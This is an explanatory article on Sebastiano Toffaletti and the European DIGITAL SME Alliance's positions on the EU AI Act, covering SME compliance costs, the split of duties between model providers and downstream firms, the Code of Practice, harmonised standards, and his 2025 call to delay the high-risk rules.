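# Sebastiano Toffaletti on the EU AI Act and small and medium-sized firms

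## Who is Sebastiano Toffaletti, and what does the AI Act ask of small firms?

Sebastiano Toffaletti heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a Brussels association of small technology firms. He argues that the companies that build large AI models should carry the main duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He and the alliance say that the small firms that use those models can neither afford the duties nor perform them. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. SME stands for small or medium-sized enterprise, which EU law defines as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

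Toffaletti has headed the secretariat of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance since 2008, according to his alliance profile, *Sebastiano Toffaletti*. An older alliance biography says he has a master's degree in management, economics and industrial engineering from the University of Bologna. Much of his public career has gone into technical standards. In 2014 he joined the Board of ETSI, the European institute behind the GSM and 4G mobile standards. He sat on it for Small Business Standards, a body that represents SMEs in standard-setting, and won new terms in 2017 and 2020, according to the alliance notices *ETSI appoints new Board until 2020* and *ETSI General Assembly* (2020). In *European SMEs and Standards*, an interview with the American standards body ASTM, he called standards an essential tool for small firms but said they can also be a barrier.

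Toffaletti's ETSI post is the most firmly dated of those he holds in late 2026. ETSI's *Our structure*, which includes a 2026 organisation chart, lists him as one of two vice-chairs of the General Assembly, its highest decision-making body. The other vice-chair is from Ericsson. The alliance's undated profile also lists him as vice chair for SMEs at the European Cyber Security Organisation, a member of the EU's High-Level Forum on ICT standardisation and of an OECD steering committee on digital tools for SMEs, and a board member of the European Internet Forum. Tech Europe's *Sebastiano Toffaletti*, a speaker biography, repeats the ETSI and cybersecurity posts and calls him a co-founder of the alliance.

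### The alliance and its texts

The alliance began in 2007 as the Pan European ICT & eBusiness Network for SME, according to Koala's *European Digital SME Alliance*, a company directory entry. Its members are about 30 national and regional associations, to which the firms belong. The alliance puts the number of firms at more than 45,000, while *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, gives about 20,000. Both totals can include firms that have never taken a view on the AI Act, and the alliance's 2022 open letter on the Act had a little over 50 signatories. The president is Oliver Grün, who also leads the German member association. The general assembly re-elected him for two years on 11 December 2024, as the alliance announced in *Elected Representatives to Drive Europe's Digital Future* (2024).

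Most of what the European DIGITAL SME Alliance has published on the Act is not signed by Toffaletti. The main signed text is his October 2025 op-ed, *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, in which he wrote that large model providers "with dedicated compliance teams can absorb these burdens but SMEs cannot" (Toffaletti, 2025). The op-ed addresses who can afford the duties, but its subject is deadlines, and he did not use it to ask for duties to move from small firms to model providers. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, an unsigned alliance statement of 2022, makes that demand and argues that small firms could not perform the duties even if they had the money. As head of the secretariat, Toffaletti answers for such statements, but that he wrote them is only a guess. His profile credits him with position papers on intellectual property,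 standards, data and skills, and does not mention AI. The alliance describes its advocacy on the Act as a campaign for lower compliance costs for companies and strict regulation of foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models.

### Duties by level of risk

What a firm owes under the Act depends mostly on what its AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The law bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The next level, high-risk, covers software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. For chatbots and systems that generate content, firms have a lighter duty to be transparent with the people who encounter them. Spam filters, games and most other software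 carry no specific duties, although the 2024 text made every firm that supplies or uses AI responsible for its staff's "AI literacy".

The Act then separates providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Suppose a firm of 40 people sells CV-sorting software that runs on a language model rented from a large AI company. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer who screens applicants with it is the deployer. The AI company is the model provider, and the software firm is downstream of it.

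Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, here the firm of 40. It must run a risk-management process for the life of the product, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give customers proper instructions. It must design the system so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system, which sets out in writing how the company does all this. Before selling the finished system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it carries out itself or, in some cases, buys from an outside body.

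The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for the models that AI systems are built on. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and the think tank CERRE (2025) describes the result as a chain of three layers: model providers, system providers, and deployers. Model providers must be transparent about their models, and those that make the most powerful ones must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. According to the guide for small firms on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a downstream firm's duties depend on the intended use of its own product, not on the power of the model. The CV-sorting firm therefore kept all its high-risk duties when the rules for models were added.

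The 2024 text phased these rules in. The bans applied from February 2025 and the model providers' duties from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside already regulated products a year later. The EU has since postponed the high-risk dates, and the law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), describes a law that takes effect in stages until 2030.

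Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in its *SME Test* (2025), repeated the Commission's 2021 finding that the high-risk duties would not affect the vast majority of SMEs. It also repeated the finding that an SME with a high-risk product would bear costs similar to a large company's. The Commission did not exempt such firms because a small software company can reach millions of people. Oddly, the Irish officials still ticked "no" on the form for compliance costs to SMEs, and "yes" for administrative costs.

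### What the 2024 text does for SMEs

Lawmakers left the high-risk duties in place for small firms but tried to make them cheaper to meet. Every member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's guidance. SMEs get priority access, free of charge. A firm can use its sandbox records as evidence of compliance. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage its tests cause to others.

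The AI Act requires the Commission to produce a simplified technical documentation form for firms with fewer than 50 staff, and national authorities to accept it. Microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff, may also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way.

Fees for conformity assessment must be in proportion to the firm's size. The Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover. For most companies the higher of the two applies, but for SMEs the lower one does, so a small firm's limit depends on its own turnover.

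The last kind of help concerns the standards that will set out in technical detail how a firm can comply. The Commission and the member states must make it easier for SMEs to help write them, and SMEs must have seats in the forum that advises the Commission on the Act. Toffaletti knows standards work from his years at ETSI, although a different organisation, CEN-CENELEC, publishes the AI Act standards. Much of the relief also depended on the sandboxes, the simplified form and the standards, none of which existed yet in 2024.

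### What compliance might cost

Consultants to the Commission made the first detailed estimate in 2021. They estimated that an average AI application cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €29,277. The compliance figure covers 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, €5,500 for extra data and security testing, and a fifth of a full-time post for supervision. A conformity assessment would add another €16,800.

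The consultancy Intellera then applied these numbers to a single firm. In *The AI Act: help or hindrance for SMEs?*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) modelled a provider with 150 staff, including 50 developers, and €23.2 million in revenue, 15% of which goes into research and development (R&D). They calculated its yearly cost in four ways.

| Scenario | Basis of the calculation | Cost per year | Share of revenue |
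|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consultants' cost per application, applied to all revenue | about €4 million | 17.3% |
| 2 | The same, applied to R&D spending only | about €611,000 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software subscriptions, compliance work and conformity assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | Scenario 3, with public support centres doing part of the work | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The €4 million figure is hard to believe because it comes from dividing the firm's whole revenue by €170,000, which implies that its 50 developers produce about 136 high-risk applications a year. Scenario 3 instead adds up €146,400 for software (nearly half of it for quality management), €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for the assessment, for a total of €301,200. The compliance figure is 4% of R&D spending, the midpoint of a range of 2% to 6%. Using 2% would lower the total to about €232,000, and using 6% would raise it to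 about €370,000.

For their lowest figure, €229,000, Pellegrino and colleagues assumed that European Digital Innovation Hubs, which are publicly funded advice centres, would do all the record-keeping and half the work of informing users for free. They also left out one-off set-up costs and the whole risk-management system, which the Act requires. The figure is therefore a subsidised running cost, under the 2021 draft of the law, for a firm that already has its tools in place. At 1% of revenue, it gives only modest support to the claim that small firms cannot afford the duties. Pellegrino and colleagues called for further research to check the model against real firms. The alliance published a summary by Pellegrino as a guest post, noting that it might not reflect the alliance's opinion.

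Other industry groups use higher numbers. In March 2026 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and several dozen others, but not the alliance, wrote to the EU's lawmakers. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) says the Commission put the cost to an SME of developing a high-risk system at up to €319,000 at first, and then up to €150,000 a year. A footnote cites the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the €319,000 but gives no source for the €150,000. The letter also cites a 2025 German study that put initial costs at €600,000 by adding compliance staff, outside certification and managers' time.

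These figures differ partly because some are yearly and others cover the first year, when a firm has to set everything up. The larger cause is probably the quality management system. On the 2021 numbers, compliance and assessment for one application cost about €46,000, a seventh of DIGITALEUROPE's €319,000. Setting up a quality management system could explain the difference, though DIGITALEUROPE did not break its figure down. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said at the time that they had left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies making AI systems already had one. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, put that cost at €400,000 or more and also called the €32 wage unrealistic. The wage matters much less, since doubling it would add about €24,000 per application.

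A start-up with no quality procedures is closer to Voss's number, while an established supplier of medical software, which has needed them for years, is closer to the Commission's. Size matters too, because a subscription costs much the same whatever the firm earns. If the fees in Scenario 3 stayed as they are, the total would be 2.2% of revenue for a firm with a turnover of €10 million (the European SME average, according to Voss) and almost 9% for a firm with €2 million, the ceiling for a microenterprise.

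## Why should the duties fall on the companies that build large models?

Estimates of compliance costs assume that a firm with enough money could do the work. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance disputed this in an unsigned statement, which its campaign overview, *Future Technologies & Artificial Intelligence*, dates to 5 October 2022. There is little on record from Toffaletti himself on the subject, and the alliance's statements on models quote only Grün.

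The argument is that small firms cannot afford to train a large model, so they use one through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back. A handful of companies supply such models, and potentially hundreds of smaller ones build products on them. If the law puts the duties on the smaller companies, hundreds of firms must pay to comply for the same few models. They could not meet some of the duties at all, because they have no access to the inside of the model. The alliance therefore asked the providers of the most advanced models to make those models conform to EU requirements "as much as possible" before selling them.

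Some officials in Brussels reasoned the same way. At an event on the French government's 2022 proposals for general-purpose AI, Irina Orssich of the European Commission argued for including it in the Act. According to SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, she said that the companies that use a model had no part in designing it and may be unable to comply, while its provider was involved from the start. In its open letter of 17 October 2022, the alliance also complained that some amendments under negotiation pushed responsibility from large developers to smaller providers and users.

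### What a CV-screening firm can do by itself

The 40-person firm that sells CV-sorting software is a good test of the argument. The alliance named five articles of the draft Act that such a firm could not satisfy alone. The middle column of the table below adds what the firm can do, which the alliance did not list.

| Duty in the draft Act | What the CV firm can do | What only the model provider can do |
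|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | List what could go wrong in hiring, test for it, have a recruiter review rejections | Show how it dealt with risks while building the model |
| Data (Art. 10) | Check the CVs it uses for testing or further training | Examine the data the model learned from |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Describe its own software, its instructions to the model and its test results | Describe the model's design and training |
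| Accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | Measure how well the tool sorts CVs and add safeguards around it | Correct the model itself |
| Quality management (Art. 17) | Write down its own procedures and follow them | Show that it had such procedures for the model |

Suppose the tool gives low scores to applicants who have taken a career break. The firm can discover this by comparing the scores of paired CVs that differ only in the break. It can then change its instructions to the model, add a correction or switch suppliers. But it cannot find out whether the fault lies in the training data, and it cannot retrain the model.

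The alliance's word "impossible" is therefore right for the training data and the model's half of the documentation, but too strong for accuracy, most of which the firm can measure from outside. For risk and quality management, the firm mainly lacks information about what the provider did. A law could make the provider hand over that information and still leave the duties with the firm. The alliance answered that the firm would then depend entirely on the provider's good faith, because the firm could not check what the provider told it. That is an argument for having somebody else inspect the model, which the alliance asked for a year later.

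### Does the risk come from the model or from its use?

Google took the opposite view in a paper it sent to the offices of EU commissioners in the summer of 2022. It argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and cannot be high-risk in themselves because nobody has yet chosen a use for them. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained the paper through a freedom of information request. Microsoft co-signed an industry letter with a more practical objection, that a model provider cannot foresee every product its customers will build. A lobby group that Microsoft founded wanted the duties to fall on whoever uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

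More than 50 institutions and AI experts responded with an open letter in April 2023. Supporters of regulation argued that only developers know how they trained their models and only they can change them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who signed the letter, said an exemption would free developers from scrutiny even though they make the most important choices about how a model works.

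Each side is right about different duties. A model provider does not know that one of its customers screens nurses for a hospital in Porto, and the risks of that screening depend on the job, the applicants and how the recruiter uses the scores. Google's argument therefore holds where Article 9 concerns the finished product, but not for the data duty, because the training data stay the same whatever the customer sells.

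Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, raised a problem for both camps. She told Perrigo that the Act sorted AI by use, but that large language models have no built-in use and even their makers do not know everything the models can do. If she is right, moving a duty to the model provider does not guarantee that anyone can perform it. The provider is still better placed than the CV firm to investigate.

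### The 2023 fight over foundation models

In November 2023, weeks before the final talks, Germany, France and Italy proposed that companies making foundation models regulate themselves through pledges and codes of conduct. The law would bind only those who sell high-risk applications. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the plan would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. The CV firm would have kept every duty and gained no legal right to information from its supplier.

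Meyer suspected that the three governments were thinking of companies at home. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a model developer with money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, co-founded the French developer Mistral and led its lobbying. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and the think tank Bruegel also opposed applying every obligation to every developer, large or small. Bruegel's concern, set out in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, was that the full set of rules would protect the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

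DIGITALEUROPE sided with the governments on 23 November. It wanted the rules for models to cover only transparency and companies to divide the remaining responsibilities among themselves. Its *Joint statement* (2023) also dismissed the idea of a "high-impact" model as unmeasurable. Like the alliance, DIGITALEUROPE claimed to speak for small firms that want to use these models. But its plan relies on negotiation, and a firm of 40 people has little power to negotiate with a company whose model it needs. Not every entrepreneur agreed with the alliance. Martin Ragan, a co-founder of Cequence.io, told the German broadcaster DW that reporting and transparency duties could put EU companies at a disadvantage against American ones.

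The alliance replied in early December, arguing that self-regulation would push compliance onto the firms that use the models. In its statement, quoted in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), the alliance said the law should deal with problems "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from".

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed that an outside body assess very large models. The law would define "very large" by computing power, number of end users and number of business users, an approach modelled on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant online platforms. Start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models would face light rules or none. Grün said the law should regulate models only "if they dominate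 the market" and should otherwise regulate applications according to their risk.

The outside assessment would have been stricter than anything the Act requires of the CV firm, which may assess its own product. It would have solved the problem of good faith, because the firm could have relied on an inspector's findings and not only on its supplier's word. The alliance gave no numbers for the thresholds and did not explain whether a model would have to pass one of the three or all of them.

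The exemption for smaller developers is hard to reconcile with the 2022 argument. If the CV firm rents its model from a small European developer, it knows no more about the training data than if it had rented from Google. Under Grün's rule, that developer would have no obligations to the firm, which would have to meet Articles 10 and 11 without help. The alliance was speaking both for firms that build on models and for firms that hope to build their own, and their interests differ here.

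### Where the 58% comes from

In its December reply, the alliance also called for a precise definition of high-risk uses. It cited unnamed researchers who said that up to 58% of AI systems could count as high-risk under the original definition.

The figure almost certainly comes from a study by appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) sorted more than 100 AI systems that companies use, following the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% as unclear. It therefore gave the high-risk share as a range from 18% to 58%. The upper end is correct only if every unclear case is high-risk.

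"Up to 58%" is thus narrowly accurate, but it leaves out that the researchers could not classify more than two thirds of those cases. The study is strong evidence of legal uncertainty, including in employment, the CV firm's own field, but much weaker evidence of how many firms would end up with the full set of duties.

*Risky Business Safe Bets*, a later study by appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives a firmer number. It examined 628 German AI start-ups and classified 142 as high-risk, or 25.4% of the 559 it could classify. Counting the 69 unclear cases as high-risk would raise the share to about 34% of the whole sample. The two samples differ, since the earlier one consists of systems that companies use and this one of start-ups. Still, a quarter of AI start-ups is a large group, and the alliance could have made its point without the 58% figure.

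The uncertainty continued after the negotiations ended. The Commission was consulting on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk until 23 June 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

### What the Act asks of model providers

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that rejected pure self-regulation. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes two levels of duty.

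Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation that explains how the model works and how the provider trained it (Art. 53). The provider must make this available to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises models, and to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It also needs a policy for respecting copyright. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence have lighter duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

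The second level applies to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) (Art. 51). Providers can challenge this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack (Art. 55).

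The European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the deal and said it met many of the alliance's requests. In *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI*, the alliance estimated that the computing threshold covered only three companies, all American. It also expected model contract clauses to help small firms in their dealings with larger companies. Grün was more guarded and warned that the EU might still prevent innovation if practical rules did not follow quickly.

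The alliance got part of what it had asked for. Computing power became the main threshold. The other two measures, the numbers of business users and end users, are in an annex among the criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model. The Act requires no outside conformity assessment of models, so the CV firm must still trust what its supplier writes, and only the AI Office can check it. The systemic-risk duties concern EU-wide dangers, and a provider can meet them without learning anything about how its model scores a CV.

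The Act gave small firms more on documentation than the alliance had proposed in December. The duty to provide it covers small model developers as well as dominant ones, so the CV firm has a right to information from either, unless the model is free and open and poses no systemic risk. Model providers also need information from the firms that use their models. Genna asks whether a provider can report all serious incidents when they happen in other companies' products.

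A small firm might also fear that adapting a model makes it a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a large model on thousands of CVs takes a tiny fraction of that, so the CV firm keeps its duties for its own product but takes on no new ones for the model.

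### The Code of Practice

The Act describes model providers' duties in general terms and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024. Providers may sign the code or show in another way that they comply.

The text would settle what suppliers tell small firms, but small firms had less access to the drafting than the suppliers did. Nearly 400 organisations took part, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, and fifteen of the invited companies, almost half, were American. About 350 other organisations, including SME representatives, could not attend. In the general meetings, they could submit questions beforehand and vote on them through an online tool, but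 they could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received minutes of the providers' workshops, despite a promise to share them.

The Commission denied any favouritism. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson said everyone involved had been able to contribute in the same ways. That is hard to reconcile with workshops for only one group. A better defence is that the Code binds the providers. Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered model developers. Mistral and the Finnish developer SiloAI were on the workshop list, so not every smaller or European company was excluded. The workshops separated companies that make models from those that build on them, and most of the alliance's members that work with AI are probably in the second group. The complaint returned in June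 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting drew to a close.

The alliance made a similar point in a joint letter with other European technology companies. The signatories argued that the rushed pace of talks on secondary legislation under the Act limits what industry can contribute and favours large firms over smaller innovators. They asked for openness about who contributes what, and for rules no stricter on European firms than on their international competitors. The summary on the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's AI page has no date and does not name the other signatories. The letter must be from 2024 or later, because there was no secondary legislation to discuss before the Act passed. The summary does not mention the Code, so the letter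 is evidence of a general complaint about process, not of a position on the Code's content.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe was more specific about what small firms stood to lose. The third draft's standard form for model documentation reserved some entries for the AI Office, so downstream firms would not see those on the model's architecture, its energy use or the provider's handling of data. The institute's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* warns that these gaps could prevent firms with high-risk products from complying with the Act. The alliance had made the same point about Articles 10 and 11 in 2022, before the law supposedly dealt with it. The institute accepted that trade secrets or security might justify some gaps, but asked the drafters to give their reasons publicly.

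Under the third draft, providers of the most powerful models also no longer had to examine the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, only to consider it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical wording. Discrimination is the most important risk for a company that sells CV-sorting software, and the change left more of the work of finding it to that company.

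The experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all model providers, and its safety and security chapter applies to those with the most advanced models (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The chairs had expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time, more than the three the alliance counted in 2023. The final version kept the documentation form (CEPIS, *European Commission Receives Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), so a firm choosing between suppliers that signed can compare them under the same headings. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

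When Toffaletti's op-ed on deadlines came out on 23 October 2025, the model providers' duties already applied, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Its powers over new models began on 2 August 2026, and its powers over models on the market before August 2025 begin on 2 August 2027. In late 2026, a CV firm that still uses one of the older models therefore cannot count on the AI Office to make its supplier hand over the documentation.

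## Why did he ask for the high-risk rules to be delayed?

The AI Act specifies what a high-risk system must achieve but often not how. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define that word. The 40-person firm that sells CV-sorting software must therefore decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, how many CVs to test, and which records would satisfy an inspector.

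Harmonised standards exist to settle such questions. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations for a standard, their committees draft it, and the national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

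In October 2025, Toffaletti argued that the high-risk rules should be delayed because most of the standards, and most of the other help the Act promised, did not exist yet. Standards are optional, and a provider can instead work out its own way to comply and defend it to the authorities. Large companies employ lawyers and engineers who can do this, but a firm without a legal department gains far more from a standard that its developers can follow step by step.

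### What the alliance asked for in 2021 and 2022

The alliance first objected that the Act relied too much on standards. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act*, an unsigned summary of its September 2021 position paper, warned that the draft moved decisions from the market to technical committees. The alliance argued that larger companies dominate those committees, so many standards are impractical for small firms, which must spend time and money just to understand them. It asked for adequate SME representation, and for either low compliance costs or public money to help firms through the assessments. Small Business Standards, which Toffaletti represented on the ETSI board, also predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft would overburden SMEs.

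The alliance made one significant error in its summary. It told members that every high-risk product would need an assessment "with a public body", but the draft let most providers, including those of hiring software, assess themselves.

In October 2022, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* listed seven demands, including an active role for SMEs in standard-setting, fines adapted to a company's size, and mandatory sandboxes designed with small firms in mind. The 2021 draft had let each member state decide whether to open a sandbox. Lawmakers met these three demands, at least on paper, in the 2024 text.

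### Who writes the standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, where Toffaletti now holds office, reportedly because officials thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

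They do not publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members. A few names came from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

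The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. The count is good evidence that business outnumbers everyone else on the committee, but it does not separate small companies from large ones, so it cannot show how many SMEs take part.

The voting rules are better evidence for the alliance's complaint. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so a firm with one office can join only one. The EU funds an organisation to speak for SMEs, but that organisation has no vote. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, and that the expert then realised "they all have the same line manager". The Commission replied that an industry majority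 is normal in such technical work. The issue was still unresolved in November 2026, when the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Disputes inside the committee also slowed the work. Large American companies wanted to reuse an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management system, but other experts objected that it covers a company's organisation, while the Act regulates products. This disagreement delayed work on quality management for more than a year. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August.

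### The October 2025 article

Toffaletti's op-ed appeared a little over nine months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. He said the law's goals deserved support, but argued that the EU was about to enforce it while firms lacked the tools they needed to comply.

Toffaletti counted 45 necessary standards. CEN-CENELEC had published 15 of them and the Commission had published none. He expected nearly half to be unfinished in August 2026. Only Spain had a sandbox ready by May 2025, and it was not fully tested. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt existing sandboxes, while ten member states had not proposed the necessary legislation. The EU project that helps countries set up sandboxes would deliver its final guidance in July 2026, a month before the deadline. Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities, the regulators that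 enforce the rules and that a small firm might ask for advice.

The numbers came from a report the alliance had published the day before. MLex's *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) summarises the report as calling for "further efforts" to have everything ready by August 2026. In the op-ed, Toffaletti asked for the date to be postponed. He wrote that enforcement for SMEs should begin no earlier than six months after all relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance are operational.

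Toffaletti's figure of 15 out of 45 makes the situation look better than it was. When CEN-CENELEC published a quality management standard in July 2026, its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called the standard the first in support of the Act. The 15 earlier documents were probably background texts, on terminology for example, and none gave firms a presumption of conformity. Toffaletti's other figure, zero, was the correct count of documents that did so in October 2025.

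A year later, there was one harmonised standard. The Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management, in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Marcelin (2026) wrote in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a research note for the European Parliament, that the rest were still in development that month. EN 18286 at least covers the duty whose cost people dispute most, but the CV firm still has no harmonised standard for managing risk, checking data or measuring accuracy.

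Toffaletti's request for six months is modest compared with what companies say they need. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 European AI providers, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports their finding that putting a single standard into practice can take 6 to 12 months. Toffaletti's figure is defensible because firms can start on the early standards while they wait for the later ones, but it leaves little room for anything to go wrong.

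The condition attached to the six months could delay the rules for much longer. Toffaletti set no final date and did not say who would decide that the tools were ready. Taken literally, his condition means that one unfinished standard, or one government that never opened its sandbox, could postpone the rules for SMEs across the EU indefinitely. It would also give the standards committee control over when the law starts. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the committee's work. They offered no proof, but tying the start date to that work would reward anyone who slowed it.

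### Was compliance impossible without the standards?

Companies must comply with the Act, but the standards are optional, so Toffaletti was wrong about the law when he wrote that companies must "demonstrate compliance with standards that don't exist yet". The CV firm could have started in 2025 by writing down its risks, testing paired CVs and keeping logs. The alliance itself offers an online questionnaire, developed with Small Business Standards and EIT Digital, that a firm can use to find out which risk level its product falls under.

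The firm could not know whether its work would be enough. If it tested 500 CVs and the standard later called for a different method, it would have to pay for testing again. Toffaletti's other description, that firms must guess and "risk costly rework", is accurate, and the cost is heavier for a firm with one product than for a company that spreads it over fifty.

The missing standards had a direct legal effect on providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. These providers may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are substitute rules the Commission can write. If neither exists, they must hire an outside body to do the assessment.

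Waiting also does little to fix the other problems with standards. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* treats their complexity, their accessibility and who writes them as issues separate from the timeline. Most standards organisations sell their standards, so small firms have to pay to read them. Standards also usually prescribe steps rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick every box and "the harm may still be there".

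The number of laws is another problem. Grün said in November 2025 that SMEs face overlapping regulations that are each justified but burdensome together. A company that makes AI for medical devices has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and a later start date does not remove the duplication.

### Who gains from a delay?

The op-ed and the alliance's campaign differed on who should get the extra time. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an undated joint letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, uses the same three counts and the same six months as Toffaletti. But in it the alliance asked for a delay for every company, until August 2027 at the earliest, with only "particular consideration" for SMEs.

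This weakens the argument. Both texts say that large companies can absorb the uncertainty because they have compliance teams. If so, there is no reason to give them more time, and a general delay removes the advantage small firms would have had from a delay that applied only to them. Large companies wanted a delay too. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include the largest technology companies, called a delay urgent and asked lawmakers to pass it quickly and leave the structural reforms for later.

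A delay for SMEs alone would have had its own problem, because software from a small firm can treat a job applicant as badly as software from a large one, and she does not know which kind rejected her. For this reason, the Commission had refused from the start to exempt small providers. The alliance may also have thought lawmakers would more readily accept one date for everyone, though it did not give that as a reason.

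Applicants have the most to lose from any delay. Until the high-risk rules apply, the CV firm has no duty under the Act to check its data for bias or to make sure a recruiter can overrule the scores. Equality and data protection laws still apply, but a rejected applicant would usually have to suspect discrimination before she could use them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

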